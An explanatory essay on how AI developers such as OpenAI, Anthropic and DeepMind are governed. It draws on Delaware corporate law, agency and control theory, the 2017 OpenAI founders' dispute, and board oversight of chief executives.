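# Governing AI organisations when incentives conflict and trust is low

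## How AI organisations are governed and where conflict enters

Corporate governance is the set of rules that determine who makes an organisation's decisions and who can appoint and dismiss those people. Developers of advanced AI mostly use the ordinary American rules, but two of the best known, OpenAI and Anthropic, have added their own. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a charity and now does business through a company that the charity controls. Anthropic, which former OpenAI researchers founded and which makes the Claude models, lets a trust choose most of its directors. Google DeepMind and xAI are parts of larger for-profit companies, and Meta is itself a for-profit company. In all three cases, founders hold most of the votes.

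OpenAI and Anthropic adopted extra governance structures to keep profit from overriding their public missions. But the directors and trustees who run these structures may have financial stakes and personal ambitions, and may distrust one another.

### The legal parts

Founders create a company by filing a charter, called a certificate of incorporation in Delaware, the US state whose law governs OpenAI and Anthropic. The charter states the company's purpose, creates its classes of shares and can replace many of the law's default rules. The Delaware Code allows a purpose as broad as "any lawful act or activity".

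A promise outside the certificate of incorporation binds a company less firmly. The OpenAI Charter, despite its name, is a statement of principles from 2018. In it, OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to building artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that outperforms people at most work) before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. According to *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a group critical of the restructuring, this promise would legally bind the new company only if its certificate of incorporation included it, and the certificate did not.

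The board of directors holds final authority over the company. Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors* puts a corporation's business under the board's direction unless the charter provides otherwise. Shareholders vote on directors and a few large matters, but they do not run the business, as the law textbook at Open Casebook emphasizes. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the board selects and oversees the chief executive, who hires the staff.

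Removal follows the same chain. Shareholders can generally vote out a director with or without a reason, but directors cannot remove a fellow director. Mondaq's *Removal of Directors of a Delaware Corporation* cites *Kurtz v. Holbrook*, a 2010 case in which the Delaware Court of Chancery, the state's business court, restated that rule. Shareholders also cannot directly dismiss an officer, such as the chief executive, unless the charter allows it, as the law firm Hodgson Russ explains in *Gorman v. Salamone*, an article on the case of that name. A majority shareholder who wants a new chief executive must therefore replace enough directors first, which makes the right to elect directors the most important control right.

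Directors owe fiduciary duties regardless of who elects them. Lawyers writing in LegalTech News describe a duty of care, which requires directors to inform themselves properly before deciding, and a duty of loyalty, which requires them to put the corporation's interests before their own.

A nonprofit has a board but no shareholders, and nobody may take its surplus as profit. Its directors commonly choose their own successors, and its rules may let them remove a colleague. They also owe a duty of obedience to the mission, as a management scholar explains in an essay for Digital Planet, a research programme at Tufts University. A nonprofit can own a business, as the Lenfest Institute owns the *Philadelphia Inquirer*. Since a charity has no shareholders to complain, a state official oversees its assets. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI is based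 on that role.

Delaware Code's *§ 362. Public benefit corporation defined* (2024) defines a public benefit corporation (PBC) as a for-profit company intended to produce a public benefit and to operate responsibly. Its shareholders can profit from it. Under Delaware Code's *§ 365. Duties of directors* (2024), its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's charter names the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

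On 29 July 2026 the Delaware Court of Chancery issued its first decision on what PBC directors owe, as Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues (2026) report in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*. Directors who sell control of an ordinary Delaware company must seek the best price for shareholders. The court held that PBC directors need not pursue that price to the exclusion of the public benefit and the people affected, according to Law360's *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (2026). The ruling gives directors more room to favour the mission but does not ensure that they will. The duty to balance interests has no fixed weights, so directors can probably comply whether they lean towards investors or the mission. A charter can set priorities for some decisions, as OpenAI's does for safety and security.

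In a trust, trustees hold property and must use it as the trust's terms direct. Most private trusts have named beneficiaries, who can object if the trustees neglect them. A purpose trust has a purpose instead of beneficiaries, so it is unclear who may object. Anthropic describes its Long-Term Benefit Trust as a purpose trust, in a statement quoted in Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Anthropic states that the trustees own no shares in the company and receive none of its profits.

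The trust holds a special class of shares. Companies use such classes to separate voting power from rights to profits. An ordinary share carries one vote and a portion of the profits, while a special share may carry ten votes, no votes, or the sole right to fill certain board seats. The letters used to name these classes have no standard meaning. Holders of OpenAI's Class N shares choose the company's whole board, whereas Anthropic's Class N shares, held mostly by strategic business partners, carry no vote except where the law requires one.

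### Who elects the directors

The table shows how the organisations are governed as of late 2026. For Google DeepMind and xAI, it shows the parent company's board because that board has final authority.

| Developer | Who elects the board | Who controls those votes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation, a charity, appoints every director of OpenAI Group, the operating company | The Foundation's own directors |
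| Anthropic | The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of seven; shareholders elect three | The trustees for the four; the seven founders, with 50.1% of votes, for the three |
| Google DeepMind (Alphabet) | Alphabet's shareholders, every year | Larry Page (27.4%) and Sergey Brin (25.3%) |
| Meta | Meta's shareholders, every year | Mark Zuckerberg (more than 61%) |
| xAI (SpaceX) | Holders of SpaceX's Class B shares elect 51%; all shareholders elect the rest | Elon Musk (about 82% of all votes and most Class B shares) |

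The founder-led companies differ more than the table suggests. The figures in Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026) show that Page and Brin hold a majority only if they vote together. Zuckerberg holds a majority of Meta's votes on his own, and shareholders complain in PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)* that he does so with about 14% of the economic interest. In a passage that TipRanks' *Risk Factors* reproduces, Meta warns investors that he can control the election of directors.

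Musk's position is even more secure. SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026 and sold shares to the public in June. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes two ways he controls the board. Each Class B share carries ten votes, and Class B holders have a separate right to elect a majority of directors. CII (2026), an association of institutional investors, objected that the separate right would last as long as a single Class B share remained.

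At Anthropic, which became a public company in November 2026, controlling the shareholder vote no longer means controlling the board. The founders' single special share gives them a majority on general matters, but they cannot use that majority to fill the trust's seats (Anthropic, *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). The trust fills four of the seven board seats (Stokel-Walker, *As Anthropic Goes Public*, 2026).

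The OpenAI Foundation alone appoints the company's directors and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Not For Private Gain points out that a two-thirds vote of shareholders can also remove directors, although shareholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. OpenAI's page lists the Foundation's own directors but not who chooses them, and the rest of the governance structure depends on that choice because the charity sits at the top.

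### Three ideas from economics

Economists have studied for half a century why people with the legal right to control a company may still fail to get what they want from it. *Theory of the Firm* (Michael Jensen and William Meckling, 1976) gives the classic account of this agency problem. An agent acts on behalf of another person, the principal, and the problem arises when their interests differ and the principal cannot watch everything the agent does.

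Suppose a founder owns all of a firm and spends $1,000 of its money on a grander office, which costs her the full $1,000. If she sells 90% of the shares and stays on as manager, the same office costs her $100 and the new shareholders $900, so she will want to spend more on such things. Buyers who foresee this will pay less for the shares, which gives the founder a reason to accept audits and spending limits. Jensen and Meckling defined agency costs as the sum of the cost of monitoring the agent (here, the manager), the cost of the agent's own guarantees, and the loss that remains despite both.

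Their principals were investors, who can at least sell their shares. An AI company with a public mission needs a person to represent that mission, because a mission cannot sell shares, vote or complain. That person is also an agent, and nonprofits try to limit the resulting problem by not paying the people who supervise them. Digital Planet notes that, by nonprofit standards, directors have a conflict of interest if they draw a salary from the organisation they oversee.

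A contract cannot fully solve the problem, because some events will always fall outside its text. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart, in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986), and Hart and John Moore, in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (1990), started from this limit. Someone must hold the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open, and they called this right residual control and identified it with ownership.

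Who owns a data centre affects how people behave years before any dispute. If an AI developer rents one for five years under a contract that does not mention upgrades, and a new kind of chip appears in the third year, the owner decides whether to install it and can charge a high price for agreeing. A developer that expects this will spend less on tailoring its software to the site, even if the tailoring would have benefited both sides.

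Charters have the same gaps. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit mandate in Anthropic's arrangements for the board to decide whether to release a powerful but possibly dangerous model. Delaware's default rule fills such a gap by giving the board the final decision, so those who elect the majority of directors hold most of the residual control. However, they exercise it only indirectly, through the directors, and only if the directors learn of the decision in time to make it.

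Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) distinguishes formal authority, the legal right to decide, from real authority, which is effective influence over the decision. In their model, a principal who has not studied a question follows the recommendation of an agent who has, if their interests overlap enough that the recommendation is likely to serve the principal well.

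In an invented example, a board studies 30% of proposals well enough to judge for itself, and its chief executive understands 80%. If the two figures are independent, the board follows the chief executive on 56% of proposals (0.7 × 0.8), although it could legally overrule every one. If the board then works harder and understands 50%, the chief executive expects to be overruled more often, prepares less and understands only 60%. The chief executive now in effect decides only 30% of proposals, but the share that nobody understands rises from 14% to 20%. Closer supervision thus gives the board more control but may leave the organisation less well informed.

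Information is only one source of real authority. OpenAI's board used its legal power to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but he was back within days after more than 90% of the staff threatened to leave. The lawyers in LegalTech News draw on this case to advise clients not to confuse legal control with actual power.

### Conflicting incentives, struggles for power and low trust

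Accounts of boardroom crises often confuse three problems. People may stand to gain from different decisions, compete over who gets to decide, or not believe what the others tell them. Each problem can arise without the other two, as a hypothetical company illustrates. Its three directors, Amara, Bertil and Chen, must decide whether to release a new AI model this spring or test it for six more months.

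Conflicting incentives can distort a board's decision even when its members trust each other. Amara, Bertil and Chen, for example, are the three members of a board deciding whether to delay the release of an AI model. Amara owns shares, and a delay would cost her $5 million. Bertil and Chen own none. Amara has told them this, they believe her, and all three accept that a majority vote will settle the matter. The board may still release the model too early, because one of its three voters has a financial reason to favour release. Bertil and Chen would learn nothing new from an audit. The remedy is either to change what Amara stands to gain, for instance by having her sell the shares, or to have her stand aside, which would leave two voters who might tie.

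People can struggle for power even when no money is at stake. Suppose that nobody owns shares, all three directors want the longer tests and each believes the others. The charter does not specify who may halt a release between board meetings. Bertil wants that power for his safety committee and Chen wants it for her audit committee. Each sincerely expects to use it better, and both begin to seek Amara's vote. They have no shares to sell and nothing hidden to disclose, so they need a rule that allocates the power and breaks ties. Real struggles for power usually involve conflicting incentives as well, because office tends to bring status and often pay.

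Low trust can do damage even where interests agree and the rules are clear. Suppose the charter gives Bertil's committee undisputed power to halt a release. Chen receives a test report with two pages missing because a scanner jammed, but she can't know that was the reason. She starts to vote against every release Bertil supports, and he takes offence and sends her less information. Clarifying Bertil's powers would not tell Chen what was on the missing pages. She needs a way to check, such as direct access to the test results or an outside auditor they both accept.

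Actual disputes tend to mix the three. Stokel-Walker recounts that an independent review attributed OpenAI's dismissal of Altman to a breakdown in trust, yet the employees who demanded his return also had a lucrative share sale at stake. This mixture makes it easy to choose the wrong remedy. If Chen persuades Amara to strip Bertil's committee of its power, the board will face a new struggle over who decides, and Chen will still not know what the tests found.

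## Contests for control among founders and with a parent company

Bertil and Chen argued under an existing charter, but founders must first agree on one, and they have no rule to fall back on if they cannot. Each founder's bargaining power depends on what the others would lose if that founder left, such as money, scientific skill or reputation. This power can fade quickly. For example, a donor matters less once other donors appear. Each founder therefore has good reason to get control rights written into the charter while the others still need that founder.

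A shared mission does not settle who gets residual control. Founders who agree that AI should benefit humanity still need someone to judge whether a particular model is safe enough to release. Caring about the mission can even make the contest worse, because each founder may think that a mistake by anyone else would be disastrous. The stakes are also high because a new organisation's founding documents leave nearly every decision to whoever holds residual control.

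### OpenAI's founders negotiate over a company

Four of OpenAI's founders took part in the 2017 negotiations. Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX, was the main donor. Sam Altman ran Y Combinator, a startup investor. Greg Brockman managed much of the daily work, and Ilya Sutskever was the leading scientist.

OpenAI was then only a charity, and it needed far more computing power than its founders had expected. In a July email that OpenAI (2024) published, Sutskever told Musk that the hardware for artificial general intelligence (AGI) might cost nearly $10 billion. By Brockman's account, Musk said the same month that a nonprofit might no longer be the right form, and Brockman and Sutskever agreed. In August, an OpenAI program beat leading players at a one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2. That night, Musk wrote that it was time for the next step.

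Shivon Zilis, an adviser who carried messages between Musk and the others, summarised what Brockman and Sutskever wanted. Her memo of 28 August, which appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, lists seven open questions. The two men would accept near-full control for Musk if he spent five to ten hours a week on the company, but not if he spent less. They wanted a way to overrule him in extreme cases and a guarantee that his control would end after two or three years, whatever happened to them. Their one fixed condition was that nobody should have absolute control of AGI. Musk replied seven minutes later that the memo was "very annoying" and that they should go and start a company.

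The talks went on anyway, and on 13 September Musk proposed a board on which he would appoint four directors and the other three founders would hold one seat each. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would change quickly. He wanted the board to grow to 12 members, and probably to 16, as new investors and independent directors joined. His four seats would then fall from 57% of the votes to 33% on a board of 12, and to 25% on a board of 16.

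That decline was less certain than it sounds, because adding a particular director would require the agreement of all but one of the existing directors. On a seven-member board that means six votes, so any two of Musk's four appointees could have kept a newcomer out and preserved his majority. Musk may well have intended to let the board grow, but the plan, as he described it in the email, let him decide whether it did. He thought this would hardly matter, because in his experience boards almost never have a real fight that one vote decides.

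The founders also had to divide the shares. Brockman and Sutskever proposed giving Musk a bare majority and taking 11% each, according to Local News Matters. Altman later testified that Musk first suggested 90% for himself, then lowered the figure but always asked for a majority, DW reports. Altman also said Musk justified the stake by saying he was the best known of the founders, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman testifies in landmark OpenAI trial* (2026). According to OpenAI, Musk also said he needed $80 billion for a city on Mars. Musk was confident enough of a deal that his wealth manager registered a public benefit corporation for it on 15 September.

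### The co-founders object

Five days later Brockman and Sutskever sent Musk and Altman an email titled "Honest Thoughts". They wrote that they had been about to make a final commitment when they realised they had made a mistake. They said the proposed structure gave Musk a path to absolute control over AGI. He had told them he did not want that, but his conduct in the negotiation had persuaded them that control was extremely important to him. For example, he insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know he was in charge, although he also said he hated the job.

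Musk had argued that the others would always have a strong check on him because they could leave. They answered that this would stop being true just when it mattered, since a company close to AGI would be much more important than any individual in it. This seems to be the best argument in the exchange. A scientist who threatens to quit a small laboratory puts the whole project at risk, but a company that already has the technology, the money and hundreds of other scientists can let that person go. Control rights that seem harmless at the start, when everyone is indispensable, may therefore become dangerous later without any change in the charter.

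They also complained that Altman, too, wanted to be chief executive, that his stated reasons kept changing, and that they could not fully trust his judgement because they did not understand what he was after. They criticised themselves for letting the prospect of money in two or three years keep them from pressing the question of control, and for staying silent because they were afraid of losing Musk and Altman as partners. This one negotiation combined private incentives, a struggle over office and a lack of trust, which Amara, Bertil and Chen met one at a time.

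Musk replied nine minutes after Brockman and Sutskever sent the email. He called it "the final straw", ended the discussions and said he would stop funding OpenAI until the two men firmly committed to stay with it as a nonprofit. Zilis reported on 22 September that Altman had also lost much of his trust in them and wanted ten days away to decide whether to keep working with them.

### Two accounts of the same months

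Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in 2024, and the founders gave their accounts under oath in spring 2026. Musk testified that his majority would have shrunk as investors joined, and compared it with his holding in Tesla, which has fallen to about 15% (Ortutay, *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings*, 2026). OpenAI answered that nothing assured this. Musk also said that the co-founders had gone back on their agreement and really wanted as much of the company as possible for themselves (Bloomberg, *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*, 2026). He admitted that he knew about the early talks on a for-profit company, but said Altman had reassured him that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit (Reuters, *Musk testifies he did not read 'fine print'*, 2026).

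Altman testified that the co-founders believed no single person should control AGI (Ruwitch, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*). He said he was particularly alarmed when Musk, asked what would happen to the company after his death, suggested it might pass to his children. Brockman described a meeting at which Musk learned he would not get control. Musk stormed around the table, and Brockman thought Musk was about to hit him (Wang, 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). Brockman also believed Musk had offered him a free Tesla to influence him, but accepted the car.

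The emails from 2017 support parts of both accounts. They show that Musk wanted a for-profit company and initial control of it, so it is hard to read the dispute as his defence of the nonprofit form against the other three. They also show that Brockman and Sutskever nearly accepted his terms, then withdrew, and admitted they had thought about the money. Musk could reasonably feel that they had changed their minds late.

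It is harder to establish what the co-founders told Musk afterwards. According to OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), in October he set conditions for continuing with the nonprofit: two more board seats, a promise from Brockman and Sutskever not to quit for some time, and a promise not to recruit staff if they did. They considered these terms but never accepted them. On 6 November, Brockman wrote about the choice in his private journal, which Musk's lawyers obtained for the lawsuit.

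He wrote that they could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because if they created a company three months later "then it was a lie". He expected a nasty fight, and thought Musk would correctly say that they had not been honest about still wanting a company without him. He wrote that it would be wrong to "steal the non-profit" from Musk and convert it without him. He also wrote that "the true answer is that we want him out".

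Musk's lawyers presented these lines as a confession. OpenAI replies that Brockman was explaining to himself why they should not accept Musk's terms, and that nobody ever told Musk they had accepted them. The longer extract that OpenAI published fits this reading fairly well, though OpenAI chose where it began and ended. The reading is hard to reconcile with Fortune (2026), which reports that Brockman and Altman assured Musk at a meeting that November that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit. Zilis conceded in cross-examination that she knew of no promise to keep it one, and her testimony carries some weight because she worked for Musk and has four children with him. But she had also told Musk in September that Brockman and Sutskever wanted to continue with the nonprofit, and Altman had told Musk that he was still enthusiastic about it himself. Even without a promise, Musk had some reason to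 think that the idea of a company had been dropped.

In another entry, Brockman asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Local News Matters dates the entry to August 2017 and Fortune to September, both during the negotiations. In the same entry, as quoted by Fortune, he called this the only chance to "get out from Elon". Brockman testified that a billion dollars would have made the effort worthwhile and that the mission always came first. He paid nothing for his stake, which is now worth nearly $30 billion. The people who resisted Musk's control in the name of the mission therefore had private incentives too. This doesn't prove that money decided Brockman's vote on Musk's terms, since rejecting them also put the new company at risk. In May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late (OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026)), so its verdict did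 not settle whose account was right.

### Musk leaves

Musk's strongest leverage was his funding, but it proved replaceable. When he withheld it during the talks, the investor Reid Hoffman covered salaries and operations, according to OpenAI. In November 2017 the other founders privately considered removing Musk from the charity's board. They said they held back because they thought it would be morally wrong, even though his departure would have made it easier to raise capital.

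On 31 January 2018 Musk told the other founders that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure" compared with Google. Andrej Karpathy, a researcher he had hired away from OpenAI to Tesla, suggested that OpenAI attach itself to Tesla and rely on it for cash, and Musk forwarded the suggestion with his approval. The others refused. Musk left the board in February and said he would build advanced AI at Tesla. Zilis described the outcome to the jury as a "weird halfway breakup", because the others accepted the nonprofit for the time being but were still interested in forming a company.

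OpenAI, a charity, created a for-profit company in March 2019. The charity's board controlled the company, and the first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in. Only a minority of the charity's directors could hold stakes in the company, and only directors without stakes could vote where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. Nobody received the majority stake that Musk had wanted. However, Altman became chief executive, and these rules about shares did little to limit the influence that a chief executive can acquire through staff, investors and information.

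### Anthropic's founders leave OpenAI

The next large dispute at OpenAI ended with a group leaving. Dario Amodei, its vice-president of research, announced his departure in December 2020, and several senior colleagues left around the same time. They publicly launched Anthropic in May 2021 with $124 million from investors.

Outsiders have often attributed the split to OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft, but Amodei denied this in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. He said that arguing with someone else's vision is unproductive, and that it is better to take people you trust and pursue your own. He was blunter with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, who profiled him for Big Technology in 2025, saying that a company's leaders must be trustworthy people with sincere motives, and that working for someone who lacks these qualities only contributes to something bad. Amodei runs a competitor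 of OpenAI, so he has a stake in how the split is explained, but his account describes a loss of trust in people more than a disagreement about a particular decision.

The economist Albert Hirschman wrote in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that when an organisation goes wrong, its members can complain and try to change it, which he called voice, or they can leave. He warned that leaving may weaken voice, because the first to go are often those who care most about quality and would have complained most effectively. This plausibly describes what OpenAI lost in 2020. The departing group could now write its own rules, but it gave up most of its influence over the organisation it distrusted, and its departure added another competitor in AI.

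Musk had told Brockman and Sutskever that their ability to leave was their greatest power. The Anthropic case partly supports him. It suggests that a group with scarce skills can leave and prosper, at least while investors are eager to fund new laboratories, but it does not show that threatening to leave will change what the original organisation does.

### DeepMind seeks autonomy from Google

DeepMind's founders faced a harder problem because they had already sold their London laboratory to Google, in 2014, for a reported £400 million. Hal Hodson reported in The Economist's magazine *1843* in 2019 that the two companies had signed an agreement before the sale that would give an ethics board control of AGI if DeepMind ever built it. This was a considerable concession on paper, but until then Google, as the owner, kept control of the budget and everything else.

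DeepMind's leaders then spent years seeking more autonomy from Google. Parmy Olson described the attempt in *Google Unit DeepMind Tried—and Failed—to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (*Wall Street Journal*, May 2021). The leaders proposed an independent legal structure like those nonprofit groups use, arguing that a single corporation should not control a technology as powerful as the AI they hoped to build. One form they considered was a company limited by guarantee, a British structure that has members instead of shareholders and is common among charities. Google would have kept funding the research.

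Google ended the talks, and DeepMind's leaders told their staff in April 2021. DeepMind stayed an ordinary part of the group, and a review council made up mostly of Google executives was to oversee its ethics. Google's reasons must partly be inferred. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019, according to its accounts, and its parent waived a debt of about £1.1 billion that year. Under the proposal, Google would have continued to bear such costs while losing the right to direct the work, which few owners would accept without something in return. Google's own products were also becoming more dependent on AI.

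DeepMind had little bargaining power when it sought independence from Google. Its staff could threaten to resign, but its leaders could not take the company with them because Google owned the shares, software and computers. The founders' best chance to secure independent control was before the sale, when Google still needed their signatures. Separation probably became even harder in 2023, when Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory.

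### What founders give up to keep control

Founders of ordinary startups face a milder version of the same choice. Noam Wasserman, a scholar of entrepreneurship, argued in *The Founder's Dilemma* (2008) that most of them must choose between wealth and control. Investors, senior managers and co-founders bring resources that make a company more valuable, and they ask for shares and influence in exchange. Among the 212 American startups he studied from the late 1990s and early 2000s, half of the founders were no longer chief executive by the time their companies were three years old, and fewer than a quarter led their companies to a public share sale.

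In *The Throne vs. the Kingdom* (2017), Wasserman estimated the trade-off between founder control and company value using data on 6,130 American startups. He counted one level of control if a founder was chief executive and another if a founder controlled the board. Each level was associated with a 17.1% to 22.0% lower valuation by investors before they added new money. If the two reductions compound, a company whose founder had both levels would be worth about $61 million to $69 million, compared with $100 million for a similar company without founder control.

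These are correlations, and causation may partly run the other way, since investors may insist on less control in companies they find less attractive. Some founders also keep control and become extremely rich, as at Meta, Alphabet and Musk's own companies. The trade-off is still useful for understanding 2017. Musk asked for a majority of the shares and both of Wasserman's levels of control. Brockman and Sutskever wrote that they would give up shares, personal control and even job security to work with him, but would not let one person control AGI. Wasserman's framework doesn't obviously cover that position, because the founders he describes want control for themselves, while Brockman and Sutskever wanted no single person to have it.

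*The First Deal* (2011), by Thomas Hellmann and Wasserman, examines how founders divide shares, using data on 1,367 founders of 511 ventures. In its model, an equal split saves founders an unpleasant negotiation but ignores differences in what they contribute. Teams were less likely to split shares equally if their members differed more in who had the idea, who had founded companies before and who had put in money. Teams that split equally received lower valuations in their first round of outside funding.

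Further tests suggested that companies with equal splits were worth less because of the kind of team that chooses equal shares, not because of the equal shares themselves. One possible explanation is that founders who avoid a hard conversation with one another will also negotiate poorly with investors. According to Zilis's memo, Brockman leaned towards equal shares in 2017, but Musk's much larger contribution of money made that unlikely. Amodei told the Stripe co-founder John Collison in 2025 that Anthropic's seven founders had taken equal shares. They had worked together for years, so their equal split may reflect existing trust more than a wish to avoid an argument.

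### Disagreement about work and about people

Psychologists have tested whether people who work together, as founders do, can argue about substance without damaging their relations. They separate task conflict, which is disagreement about the content of the work, from relationship conflict, which is personal friction. Many textbooks once taught that task conflict helps a team because it brings out more ideas.

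Carsten De Dreu and Laurie Weingart combined the results of 30 studies in *Task Versus Relationship Conflict, Team Performance, and Team Member Satisfaction* (2003) and found that teams with more task conflict or relationship conflict tended to perform worse. After correction for measurement error, the average correlation with team performance was −0.23 for task conflict and −0.22 for relationship conflict. Each accounts for about 5% of the variation in performance, which is a modest effect. Relationship conflict had a stronger link to how satisfied members were with their team, with a correlation of −0.54, compared with −0.32 for task conflict.

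Nine years later, Frank de Wit, Lindred Greer and Karen Jehn repeated the analysis with far more data in *The Paradox of Intragroup Conflict* (2012), covering 116 studies and 8,880 groups. Relationship conflict was still correlated with worse performance (−0.16), but the correlation for task conflict was close to zero (−0.01). They also measured process conflict, disagreement about how to organise the work and who is responsible for what, and found a correlation of −0.15.

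The link between task conflict and performance varied around the average. It was more favourable in top management teams than in other groups, in studies that measured financial results or the quality of decisions, and where task conflict and relationship conflict did not tend to occur together. Senior managers may benefit more from disagreement because their problems have no routine answer, or because they are better at keeping arguments impersonal.

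I would not apply these numbers directly to AI organisations. Most of the groups were ordinary work teams or student groups, and the studies mainly recorded correlations, so poor results may have caused some of the conflict. Financial performance is also a doubtful measure for a board that is supposed to sacrifice profit when the mission requires it.

The distinctions between types of conflict carry over better. A founders' dispute about who will be chief executive resembles process conflict more than task conflict, so the favourable results for top teams give little reason to expect it to help. *Task Conflict and Relationship Conflict in Top Management Teams* (2000), a study of 70 such teams by Tony Simons and Randall Peterson, may help explain why such disputes turn personal. Where members trusted one another, task conflict was much less likely to come with relationship conflict. Simons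 and Peterson suggested that people who distrust a colleague read an objection as a sign of hidden motives.

Musk seems to have read "Honest Thoughts" in this way. Brockman and Sutskever had held back their objections to the structure for weeks because they feared his reaction, so the objections reached him when he thought the deal was nearly done. By then he could take a reasonable argument about absolute control as evidence that they had been planning to start their own company with his money.

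## What a board can learn about its chief executive

From 2019 OpenAI had a full-time chief executive and a part-time board with the legal power to dismiss him. Part-time directors usually have other jobs and see little of the organisation between meetings. The chief executive largely controls the agenda, the papers they receive and which managers present to them. Yet judging the chief executive is one of their main tasks, as David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, told the jury in Musk's lawsuit. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that Schizer, whom Musk's lawyers paid $1,500 an hour as an expert witness, also said a board should not accept a chief executive who fails to give it complete and reliable information.

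Directors may not notice that something is missing. Chen, in the earlier example, could see that her test report lacked two pages. If nobody had told her about the tests, she would not have known to ask about them.

### Why a stricter board may learn less

In Aghion and Tirole's model, close supervision can discourage a chief executive from gathering information. *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2005) studies a chief executive who already has the information and must decide whether to share it.

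In the model, a company must choose one project. The chief executive knows which options are realistic. The directors have expertise that would help pick the best one, but they can use it only if they know the options too. The chief executive shares this information or withholds it, and the directors then choose how closely to monitor her, which determines their chance of taking over the decision. If they do not take it over, they advise her and she decides.

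The chief executive wants a somewhat different project from the one that would be best for shareholders, and she also values being in charge. Sharing information gets her better advice. But it also makes the directors more likely to take over, because they gain more from controlling a decision they understand. She therefore shares only if:

value of better advice ≥ extra chance of being overruled × cost of being overruled

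Sharing information with the board leaves the chief executive worse off overall, though she benefits slightly because informed directors who overrule her will choose better than uninformed ones. A more independent board is more willing to overrule her whether or not it is informed, so sharing information with it adds more to her risk of being overruled.

The numbers in this table are illustrative and do not come from Adams and Ferreira. The chief executive gains 10 points from better advice and loses 50 if she is overruled.

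| Board | Chance of overruling her if she withholds | Chance if she shares | Expected cost of sharing | What she does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Friendly | 5% | 15% | 5 points | Shares |
| Moderate | 10% | 30% | 10 points | Just willing to share |
| Strict | 15% | 45% | 15 points | Withholds |

The strict board overrules 15% of the chief executive's proposals, the same share as the friendly board, but without knowing what she knows. Its advice on the other 85% is also worse. The moderate board does best of the three because it overrules her twice as often as the friendly board and still learns everything she knows.

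Friendly boards are not always better. If the chief executive cares little about control, or badly needs advice, she will share information even with a strict board. Strictness also works better when directors can often learn the facts without her. With its own source of information, the strict board in the table would overrule 45% of her proposals and understand each of them. Adams and Ferreira concluded that making a board more independent is not enough to improve governance, because the board also needs better access to information.

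A board with a public mission may find it harder to get information from its chief executive than the boards in the model, whose directors want the company to be as valuable as possible. Adams and Ferreira found that the more directors' aims differ from the chief executive's, the less informative their advice is, because they slant it to influence the decision. A chief executive who wants to release products quickly may therefore expect little useful advice from directors who care most about safety, and so have less reason to tell them anything.

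It is hard to say how strong these effects are in practice. Adams and Ferreira thought the amount of information managers share with their boards would be hard to measure. Adams (2009) later used a large survey to examine whether directors' advisory role encourages the exchange of information, and found that directors differ in how they see their roles. The model is more useful for explaining chief executives' incentives than for predicting how a particular chief executive will behave.

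It also leaves out lying, since its chief executive can only share information or withhold it. A false report can do more damage than silence. Suppose directors discover that two of the last twenty reports they received were false. They cannot tell which of the other eighteen to rely on and do not have time to check them all. Even if the chief executive then tells the truth, she cannot easily inform them, because they no longer know when to believe her.

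### What OpenAI's directors complained of

Much of the evidence about OpenAI's board before November 2023 comes from Musk's lawsuit. Parts of several 2025 depositions (sworn pre-trial interviews) became public before the case reached a jury, according to Sources' *20 revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit*. By autumn 2023 the board had six members. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked at OpenAI. The three independent directors were Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora.

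Toner testified that she learned of ChatGPT's release in November 2022 from screenshots on Twitter. She was not surprised, because she "was used to the board not being very informed about things", and she concluded that Altman was not motivated to help the board oversee him (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026). Shivon Zilis, then a director, said that the whole board had expressed extreme concern about the lack of communication. Zilis has close ties to Musk, but her account agrees with Toner's on this point.

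Zilis also worried about a possible deal with Helion, a nuclear energy company that had no product and in which Altman and Brockman had both invested. Directors need particularly good information about such a deal because the people proposing it may gain personally.

McCauley joined OpenAI's board in 2018, cautiously optimistic that the organisation's nonprofit structure would withstand pressure from investors. She testified that this structure depended on leaders keeping the board informed. She accused Altman of lying and resisting oversight, and said that senior managers had also brought concerns to the board. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said. She believed that others at OpenAI had begun to copy his behaviour, creating what she called "a culture of deceit" (Lopatto, 2026).

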